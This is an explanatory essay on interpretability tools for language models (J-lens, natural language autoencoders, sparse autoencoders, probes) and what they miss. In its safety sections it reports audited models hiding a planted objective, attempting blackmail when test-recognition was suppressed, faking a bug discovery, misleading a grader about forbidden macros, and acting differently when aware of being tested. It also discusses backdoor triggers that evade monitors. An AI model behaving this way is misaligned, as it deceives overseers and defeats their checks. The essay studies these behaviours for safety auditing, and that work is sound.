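The J-lens selects directions by how later layers use them, regardless of how much the activations vary along them. Suppose the activations have a hundred times as much variance along one direction as along a second, perpendicular one, but later layers ignore the first and amplify the second in the same way in every passage. The lens will select the second, which holds about 1% of the variance. If later layers used the first direction instead, the lens would select that one and explain about 99%. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions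 the lens selects can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance.

The formula also suggests that the lens will miss signals whose effects change from one word to the next, such as a word's part of speech, or depend on the context, because these effects partly cancel out in the average. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the J-lens's directions did have larger and more consistent effects than random ones. They propose a variant to pick up fast-changing signals, and it worked in their small artificial test.

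Any measure of "share of function" must also specify which function it covers. J-space is nearly indispensable for two-step questions but apparently irrelevant to line breaks, so a single percentage for how much of the model's work it does would depend on how much weight each kind of work is given.

### Why NLAs score 60–80% and J-space under 10%

The NLAs described in the previous section reproduce 60–80% of the variance in activations from a few hundred words of text. J-space, which also consists of words, reproduces less than 10%. The figures are compatible because the words go through very different decoders and the scores are measured from different starting points.

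An NLA's reconstructor is a language model that has learned how activations depend on text. If the description mentions a banana bread recipe, the reconstructor can guess much of what usually accompanies such a passage, including its style, its likely grammar and other signals missing from the description, and every correct guess counts toward the reconstruction score.

In the J-space calculation, each of the 25 words contributes only one fixed direction multiplied by one positive number. A grammatical signal that usually occurs with "banana" can't be guessed from the word, and counts only if it lies along one of the chosen directions. The team then subtracts what random directions would have explained. For example, if the word directions explained 13% and the random ones 5%, the published figure would be 8%. An NLA's FVE has no such deduction, only the usual comparison with the average activation.

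The same Anthropic paper describes a method in between, the oracle lens. For each activation, a trained model proposes a short list of phrases, such as ten phrases of four tokens each. A second model, trained beforehand and then frozen, turns each phrase into a direction, and the method reconstructs the activation as a sum of these directions with positive weights. Because the second model is frozen, it can't adapt to false phrases the way an NLA's reconstructor can.

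| Method | What it keeps | How it rebuilds the activation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA | Up to 500 tokens of text | A language model trained together with the writer | 60–80% |
| Oracle lens | A short list of phrases | A positive sum of one direction per phrase | 31% on average |
| J-space | About 25 single tokens | A positive sum of fixed word directions | At most 10%, beyond random directions |

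The 31% isn't strictly comparable with either of the other figures, because it comes from Haiku 4.5 and the team first rescaled the activations so that every direction had about the same variance. The order still makes sense, since a decoder with more freedom can reconstruct more. The team also suggests that the gap arises because the oracle lens extracts only what the model could report, while an NLA is meant to reproduce the whole activation.

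A reconstructor trained only on the J-lens's top 25 words would probably score well above 10%, because those words reveal a lot about the topic. Training one would show how much of the gap comes from the decoder and how much from the words.

### Concepts without a word of their own

The basic J-lens can name only concepts that fit in one token. It shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black", so a reader has to guess the rest. Some of the 90% or more outside J-space may therefore be concepts that the model could easily report in two or three tokens.

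The team's partial remedy, the template lens, derives a direction for each of about 12,700 common words from the model's average activation just before it would say that word. It worked about equally well on two-step prompts for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. When the team replaced "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven", the model changed its answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and certain irrelevant words keep appearing near the top of its lists.

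A model's vocabulary affects what researchers can see. In a public review that Anthropic invited, an interpretability researcher described a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases. Tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences, such as the first line of a poem that hadn't been introduced as one. Weakening these tokens seemed to make the model worse at recognizing what kind of text it was reading. These results are early, but an English-only vocabulary might have had no single token for this step.

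Even with a complete vocabulary, the J-lens would only list words, without showing how the model connects them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could represent a fact about spiders or three unrelated thoughts.

### The first third of the layers

J-lens lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. The team leaves open whether these layers contain nothing the model could report or contain something reportable that the lens fails to read.

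One of their experiments suggests that the model itself changes at this depth. They replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other. The team measured this without the J-lens, so the boundary isn't purely an artefact of the tool. The earlier layers may still hold information that the model can report.

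There is also good reason to expect the lens to fail there. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if activations followed a normal distribution, J would be the best possible linear prediction of the model's average later outputs. In practice, J's predictions are worse because the later layers aren't linear and the activations aren't normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both causes were largest in the early layers, which have the most computation still ahead of them. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are too far from normal for this account to explain the lens, but their objection is compatible with the lens doing badly where the errors are large.

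The method for building the J-lens can probably also be improved. When Yan and colleagues averaged over only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest effects, the lens showed the expected intermediate concepts at about 18% more combinations of layer and position. The original J-lens therefore misses some content that a better lens of the same kind can reveal, and the measured size of J-space could change with how the lens is built.

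### What outside tests have found

The invited reviewer considered the paper strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a shared form. He saw the J-lens as a noisy approximation of that store, so it will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. On this view, a J-lens list is a good source of hypotheses about what a model is doing, but weak evidence for them.

He also considered a simpler explanation of the two-step results. "France" and "Paris" might share a general "Frenchness", so that swapping the country also swaps its capital, with no second step. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But in the Qwen replication, the two swaps were about equally effective on some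 prompts.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the original method to a Qwen model and to two looped models, which pass an activation through the same layers repeatedly. On the looped models, the lens gave no useful readings when it targeted the last pass. After the researchers changed the target, swapping word directions changed the models' answers as predicted. The causal results therefore aren't unique to Claude, although the lens may need adjusting for a new architecture.

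A test on GPT-2 gave very different results. A self-described beginner built J-lenses for the small and medium versions, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and compared them with the logit lens. On 60 new prompts, he measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model went on to predict. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers he tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, roughly tying at the other.

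He then tested both lenses on the next five tokens, where the J-lens should have an advantage because it includes effects on later positions. In the small model, the J-lens typically gave these tokens probabilities several thousand times lower than the logit lens did. The gap was smaller in the medium model, but it grew from about 140 times for the next token to about 1,400 times for the fifth.

Using 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the J-lens's average ranking in early layers about twentyfold, but it still lost the comparison at every layer. The improvement may have come from removing massive activations at the start of a text that had distorted the average.

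This is good evidence that the J-lens predicts GPT-2's words poorly. The Anthropic team had found the same weakness in Claude, where the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. They regard this as a strength, because a lens that predicts the output tends to hide the intermediate steps. The logit lens is also hard to beat on GPT-2, where it works fairly well. It fails completely on some other models, such as BLOOM and OPT, according to work cited in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). The bad results for later tokens are harder to dismiss, although the J-lens shows what an activation promotes across many contexts and was not designed to predict a particular text.

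The GPT-2 test didn't look for unspoken intermediate concepts, swap any of them or measure the size of J-space, so it isn't evidence for or against the paper's main findings. It also doesn't settle whether small models have a J-space, and the Anthropic team doesn't know how J-space changes with model size. A fair test would need questions that involve an unspoken step and that the model can answer reliably, and GPT-2 may be too weak to answer many of them.

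## Has anything relevant to safety been found in what the tools miss?

In several cases, one tool has revealed something relevant to safety that another missed, such as a hidden objective that SAEs did not expose. There is also fairly direct evidence that SAEs discard information about whether a user's request is harmful. But nobody has shown that a model in public use has a dangerous behaviour hidden in the part of its computation that every tool misses.

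### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers often test auditing tools on models with a planted flaw, because then they know what the tools should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the mistakes of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of a human judge.

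Marks and colleagues first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. The biases ranged from harmless ones, like a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, like an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

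The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the run, also use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. To succeed, it had to do more than notice that the model put chocolate in its recipes. It had to find the root cause, that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had checked against 22 reports they graded by hand.

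In an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, similar agents succeeded when their SAE's training data included the documents about the Oxford paper and failed when it didn't. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their tools on general text without these documents. Both tools read the same layer, just before the model's midpoint.

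| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Agents succeeded more often | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage, with the invented paper | No benefit, since searching already worked well | No reliable improvement |

Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the data. The agents with all the data seemed to assume that the problem came from later stages, and mostly searched there.

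In a typical successful run without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and ran the NLA on the response. In some of its descriptions, the NLA identified the chocolate as an instance of a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but the agents found none for the idea that connected the biases. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found, so its main contribution was revealing this connection.

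Finding the root cause depended on the choice of layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The team used that depth for most of its other work, so an auditor who kept to it would probably have missed the root cause.

The missing concept may have been in the SAE's reconstruction error, or the SAE may have spread it over several latents that nobody would label "reward-model bias". The NLA also had an advantage, because its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the invented paper. The verbalizer might have detected the chocolate in the activation and produced the rest from what it had already learned. Where the answer came from may not matter to an auditor, but it matters for working out what the SAE lost.

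The J-lens provides some independent evidence, since it is a fixed matrix at each layer and can add much less knowledge of its own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied it to a model with the same hidden objective. At the start of the model's responses, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias", even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared there for any prompt in a comparison model without the objective. The concept was therefore probably present in the activations.

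The reviewer Anthropic invited to assess the J-lens paper was very impressed by this result. But he suspected that this kind of training makes a model represent one narrow subject all the time. If so, a hidden objective that arose by accident could be much harder to find.

### Harmful requests and linear probes

Linear probes offer a more direct way to test what an SAE discards. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes w·x + b from an activation x, using learned values for w and b, and answers "yes" if the result is positive. If it receives the SAE's copy x̂ instead, it computes

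w·x̂ + b = (w·x + b) − w·e

where e is the reconstruction error. If e contains nothing relevant to the property, the last term is small and the probe works about as well as before. If a probe does worse on the copies even after researchers retrain it on them, the SAE has lost or distorted some of the information.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Probes on the original activations were almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from their training data. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations.

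This is the best evidence that an SAE's error can contain information relevant to safety. It doesn't show that SAEs can never capture that information. When the team trained SAEs on chat data, the gap between SAE-based classifiers and ordinary probes shrank by about half, so part of the problem was the kind of text the original SAEs were trained on.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues made a broader comparison across 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025. They looked for conditions in which SAEs might help, such as few examples, incorrect labels or unfamiliar test data. SAE-based classifiers won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. This is evidence that SAE latents add little to ordinary classifiers, but it is weaker evidence about what the error contains.

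The Google DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, although it still released the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs later that year. Probes also have an important limitation, since researchers need to know what they are looking for and collect labelled examples of it. SAEs should have an advantage when nobody knows what is wrong with a model, but they didn't help in the reward-bias audit, which tested that situation.

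SAEs can capture a safety-relevant feature that a routine label would misdescribe. The J-lens paper describes a feature that was most active on technical prose, such as a passage about measuring the Hubble constant, so a reader might label it "technical exposition". But the J-lens words for the feature's direction included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages that activated it included hoaxes and April Fools' papers. The feature was also active on a safety test. When researchers suppressed it, the number of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 28 out of 50 to 10.

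### Recognizing a test without saying so

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change that behavior. Developers mostly detect this awareness when the model writes that a situation looks like a test, so they miss any awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for such unspoken recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. A language model then classified whether each description indicated that Opus was treating the situation as a test, and one positive description was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model's labels matched theirs 97% of the time.

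The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned a test. The blackmail evaluation, described below, was the only one in which Opus mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts.

Because one description in 50 is enough, even a very low error rate could produce readings like these. If the process wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

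1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

For comparison, the team ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding. It flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a reading just above 5% is weak evidence on its own.

The better evidence comes from experiments that should change how much a situation seems like a test. On six evaluations, the team steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the NLA readings rose and fell as expected. The team also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some differences were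 small enough to be noise.

These results make it likely that the readings track evaluation awareness, but they don't show how common that awareness is. The percentage depends on how many tokens the researchers sample, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model recognized a fifth of the tests.

In the blackmail evaluation, an AI assistant learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. This was the one case where using the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own words did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the remarks about a test were a small part of them. If such a remark is 20 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 22% chance of including any of it.

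But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to these remarks didn't indicate awareness either. The NLA missed something the model was writing openly, which is a good reason not to be reassured by a negative reading.

The J-lens gives broadly similar results. The J-lens team scored each activation by how strongly it promoted the words "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words. They scored about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6, 198 of which the NLA method had flagged. A randomly chosen flagged position had an 85% chance of scoring higher than one chosen at random from a comparison set of 594 unflagged positions. The score also fell on all 11 evaluations when the prompts became more realistic, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

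This agreement is useful for comparing large groups of transcripts but not for finding individual cases. Suppose a threshold on the J-lens score catches two-thirds of the flagged positions and 15% of the others, which is about what an 85% score allows. It would pick out roughly 130 of the 198 flagged positions, along with 14,000 others. Some of those 14,000 might be cases the NLA missed, but nobody could tell which.

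### What happens when the recognition is removed?

The J-lens team tested whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. The J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when the model read about its own shutdown. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which were early signs that it considered the scenario artificial.

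The researchers then removed the directions for a list of words related to testing and fiction. They generated 30 responses to each of six versions of the prompt, with and without this change:

| | Normal model | Test-related words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that mentioned a test | 71% | 3% |
| Responses that attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most responses, the altered model still refused to blackmail anyone, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. So its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognizing the test. But its blackmail rate was 7%, compared with zero in the ordinary evaluation.

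The invited reviewer doubted how much this shows about the model's internal reasoning. Removing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word. A model that has written "this is clearly a test" will probably behave differently afterwards, so the intervention may have worked by changing what the model wrote rather than any silent recognition that it was being tested. He suggested that banning these words from the output might also have greatly reduced how often the model said it was being tested.

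He still expected some real effect, because the normal model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. A rough calculation supports his view. About 52 of the 180 normal responses didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce a 7% blackmail rate, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing no blackmail in those 52. The calculation is rough because those responses may have come mostly from particular versions of the prompt.

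Other examples don't involve any intervention. In one audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text hinted at deception. In another audit, Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fabricated news that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored the news and wrote about invented research progress. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. The reviewer said he wouldn't have thought of this explanation.

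The J-lens also detected a problem that safety training had only partly removed. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became more broadly misaligned. Later training made it behave well in ordinary chat, but not when it worked as a coding agent. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "secretly" and "trick" were still prominent in the J-lens readout at the start of its responses, while a comparison model showed almost none. The J-lens found nothing on prompts that didn't involve coding, so an auditor who used it only on chat prompts would still have missed the problem.

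### Where the J-lens missed what the NLA found

To compare the tools more systematically, the J-lens team gave an AI investigator six transcripts from the NLA study and 18 claims to check about what Opus 4.6 had been doing internally. A judge scored each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for evidence. With the J-lens, the investigator did about as well as with the NLA on four transcripts and much worse on the other two:

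| Transcript | Score with the J-lens | Score with the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives an even number, for a reward, when asked for an odd one | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| The model replies in Russian to an English message | 6.0 | 9.9 |

The comparison favours the NLA because the answers counted as correct came from the NLA study. A low J-lens score could mean either that the J-lens missed something real or that the NLA reported something that wasn't there.

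Outside evidence supports the NLA's account of the Russian case. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and an early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker even before it reached the word "vodka". At those positions, the J-lens showed no words specific to Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the drink wasn't the deciding clue.

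The NLA's account led the team to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Training on these examples would teach a model to look for subtle signs of a user's native language. The NLA therefore seems to have found something real that the J-lens missed. However, the investigator could read the J-lens at only one layer, and it may have shown the information at another.

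### Findings from newer models

Anthropic has since used interpretability tools in its assessments of newer models. In an early audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and included the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. NLA descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead a grader, although it never wrote that it was. According to Anthropic's summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic also reports significant evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading, which the model did not always put into words.

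The most recent figures come from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings linked the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

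The post argues that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common evaluation awareness is. It also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The second objection seems especially important because a model that recognizes a test might become more honest, more cautious or just more talkative, and the 43% figure doesn't distinguish between these.

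An experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which shares the system card, suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task and a prompt change chosen because it seemed likely to have an effect. The prompt also told the models about the test, so the experiment didn't measure how often they work this out on their own.

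Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common and models' covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

### Could the danger be in the last few percent?

In each of these examples, at least one method found the problem. A more pessimistic argument is that a dangerous behaviour could be in the few percent of a computation that the tools leave unexplained.

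As an analogy, suppose a biologist can explain 90% of the variation in how much of each protein a bacterium makes, and regards the rest as noise. None of the proteins the biologist has found works above 40 °C, so heating the bacterium above that temperature should kill it. But it survives, because a folded strand of RNA opens in the heat and triggers the production of protective proteins. The folding of RNA was part of the 10% that the biologist had dismissed.

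Evolution shaped the whole bacterium, including the 10% that the biologist treated as noise because it didn't fit the explanation. Training likewise shapes a whole network, so useful computation need not be confined to the parts that SAEs or transcoders describe well. If developers train a model to look safe according to a tool, the training could remove the bad behaviour or move it into the part of the network that the tool doesn't cover.

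Models use what SAEs fail to reconstruct, and J-space shows that a small share of the variance can be essential. SAEs and transcoders for large models often leave 10–40% of the variance unexplained, which is more than the last few percent.

However, the argument doesn't show that the unexplained part is likely to be dangerous. Evolution favours bacteria that survive attempts to kill them, whereas ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text and giving answers that people or other models rate highly. The unexplained part probably helps with those tasks too, and most of it may be as harmless as the features that track line length. It is an open question whether any of it supports harmful behaviour, and how often training against a tool would hide such behaviour from the tool.

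Very rare behaviours pose a further problem that better reconstruction would not solve, because a tool can't reveal a computation in activations the model never produced during the audit. If a behaviour occurs on one prompt in a million, a team that examines 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of seeing it.

### Triggers that can't be put into words

A backdoor is a planted behaviour of this rare kind. The model acts normally until a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may be unable to state its trigger, so an NLA built from that model could miss it too.

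An NLA might fail to describe a backdoor's trigger for two reasons. Someone can train a backdoor into a model purely through examples, without giving it a sentence that describes the trigger, so the trigger may be hard to put into words. Even if the trigger were easy to put into words, an NLA trained on ordinary text would hardly ever encounter it, so the NLA would get almost no training in describing it.

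Models seem to do some arithmetic outside J-space, as well as line breaking. When Sonnet 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in turn. But exchanging the word directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition probably took place elsewhere in the activations. The J-lens team suggests that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might also run outside J-space.

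The success of the reward-bias audit isn't much reassurance here, because the NLA needed to recover an objective that the model had already read about in plain English documents. A trigger learned only from examples would be a harder test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the worry speculative and say it doesn't seem to have been a barrier in their audits so far. But an audit that missed such a trigger would produce the same result as an audit of a model without one, so successful audits can't rule one out.

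## Must every readable summary hide something?

There are more possible activations than texts short enough to read, so some activations that differ must get the same description, whatever the training method. Whether this hides anything a reader needs to know depends on which differences matter to the reader, and on whether the summary has to be right on every input or only on typical ones.

### The counting argument

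Suppose a tool describes each activation in at most 500 tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so the text carries at most

500 × 16.6 ≈ 8,300 bits

An activation of 8,192 numbers, at 16 bits each, has room for

8,192 × 16 ≈ 131,000 bits

There are about 2^8,300 possible texts for about 2^131,000 possible activations, so each text must cover about 2^122,800 activations on average. The shortage is worse in practice because nearly all of those texts are gibberish. If a language model predicts English with a loss of 2.0 nats per token, each token carries about 2.9 bits, so a readable 500-token description carries only about 1,400 bits.

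A vector can have room for more information than it actually holds. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) tested how much text one vector can hold by adjusting an input vector until a frozen language model could reproduce a chosen passage from it. The longest passage had 1,568 tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that the limit depends on the model used. Cramming also made the model lose some of its capabilities, which suggests that it could reproduce a passage without being able to use it normally. These vectors were also made specifically to store the passages, so they are weak evidence about how much an ordinary activation holds.

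### What the prompt already determines

The bigger problem with the argument is that a model never produces most of those 2^131,000 vectors. Its weights and the text so far completely determine each activation. An auditor usually has both, so the activation adds no information in Shannon's sense, which is the standard measure of how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

H(activation | prompt, weights) = 0

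A 100-token prompt carries at most about 1,700 bits. A 500-token summary has more than enough room to identify the prompt uniquely, for example by copying it.

The activation also determines the prompt, at least in theory. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that under standard training, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same activation. They also recovered exact prompts from one layer's activations at all positions. Their algorithm tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed activation, then does the same at the next position.

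The proof treats activations as numbers with unlimited precision, and Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can give two prompts the same vector. This becomes unavoidable beyond about 7,900 tokens, because there are then more possible prompts than vectors of 131,000 bits.

But a reader who has the prompt may still be missing something. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied twelve models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They used the NLA verbalizers published for the original models, without retraining them, and asked the models for the secret with prompts that contained none of the three words. On this identical text, the NLA descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12–25% of positions and another model's secret word at no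 more than 2.8%.

The secret word, "moon", came from the weights, which an auditor also has, so even this word isn't new information in Shannon's sense. But nobody can find it by reading billions of weights. Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, so it is a poor guide to what a summary hides from a person.

### Information that a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose a measure of information that accounts for how much computation the reader can do, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is a set of encrypted messages from an opponent. The messages contain the opponent's plans in Shannon's sense, because someone with unlimited computation could break the code, but they are useless to anyone who can't break it.

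Let V be the set of prediction methods that a reader can use, and let Y be the property the reader wants to know. Each method f takes an observation x and gives a probability to each possible value y. The reader's remaining uncertainty, and the usable information that X provides about Y, are

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y given x), over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

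For example, suppose that half of a set of requests are harmful, all of them are in a simple cipher, and the reader can use only linear classifiers to tell which are harmful. Without any information, the best guess is 50%, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The enciphered text doesn't help a linear classifier, so it provides 0 usable bits. Now suppose the model deciphers the request in its early layers, and a linear classifier on a middle-layer activation always assigns 99% probability to the right answer. The remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.01 bits, so the activation provides about 0.99 usable bits.

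The activation is a function of the request, so it can't contain more Shannon information than the request does, but the model's computation has made that information usable. Xu and colleagues regard capturing this change as the main advantage of their measure, because it explains why a neural network's layers are worth having. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to comparisons between networks for a similar reason. Comparisons that don't limit how one network's activations can be translated into another's assume unrealistically powerful translators.

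We can say that a summary hides a property if the model's later layers can use that property but a person who has the prompt and the summary can't predict it. By this standard, the raw activation hides almost everything, because a person can predict very little from a list of 8,192 numbers. A summary that throws away most of the activation's bits can therefore reveal more to a person than the activation itself.

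Under this definition, there is no single amount of hidden information, because the amount depends on the property and the reader. For a human reader, nobody can write down the set of predictions the person is able to make. FVE avoids this problem by using a convenient reader. Xu and colleagues show that for a reader limited to linear formulas with a fixed spread of errors, usable information is the fraction of variance explained multiplied by the total variance. If an NLA's reconstructor replaces the linear formula, the same calculation gives the NLA's FVE, so FVE measures the information usable by the reconstructor rather than by a person.

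A text description of an activation can also tell a reader nothing they couldn't get from the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods older than NLAs in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model and asks about it, while LIT first trains the language model to answer such questions. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, LIT was right 64% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. The same model also scored 64% when given only the prompt text.

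Li and colleagues then taught a target model made-up facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. The target learned the facts, but both methods scored 0% on all six attributes. After they taught the verbalizer facts of this kind too, it got some answers right, but it also got some right when it read activations from a target model that had never learned them. Some of these were probably guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but none can have come from the activations of a model that didn't know them.

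The secret-word result is more encouraging because the verbalizers recovered something that was in neither the prompt nor their own training. They probably succeeded partly because "moon" is an ordinary word that they could already produce. A verbalizer probably does much worse on a concept it has no words for.

### Which differences disappear

Any lossy compression method has to treat some different things as the same. Which ones it merges depends on how it measures error. A compressed photo usually drops fine variations in colour that people rarely notice. It looks good in an album but may be useless to someone who wants to measure the colours.

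An NLA's score compares the rebuilt activation with a single target. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this training doesn't require a description to rule out other accounts of the same activation. The difference between "the model believes it is being tested" and "the prompt looks artificial" matters to an auditor. But if both phrases lead to nearly the same reconstruction, training doesn't push the verbalizer to choose carefully between them. Experiments may not separate them either. Šekrst and Geld note that when researchers make the prompts more realistic, a state that only represents how artificial the prompt looks would respond in the same way as one that represents a belief about being tested.

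SAEs merge different things, because they keep whatever helps rebuild the activation from a few latents. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, ask what an SAE would look like if its goal were the shortest description instead. They imagine sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then, for each activation, a list of the active latents and their strengths. The length of each list is roughly

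(active latents) × (bits per strength + log₂ of the total number of latents)

A public SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, with 65 active at a time. Each active latent takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so describing an activation takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

At the opposite extreme, an SAE could have one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens, much like the infinitely wide SAE described earlier. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a description length of 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives the correct figure, 7 + 128 × 15.6 ≈ 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. It also leaves 7% of the variance unexplained, whereas the SAE with one latent per passage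 would be exact.

With the corrected figure, we can also see a problem with judging descriptions by length alone. Ordinary text is predictable, so a good compressor might need only 4 bits per token instead of 15.6, or about 500 bits for the whole passage. The shortest exact description of the activation is then probably the compressed prompt, with GPT-2 as the decoder, which doesn't explain the activation at all.

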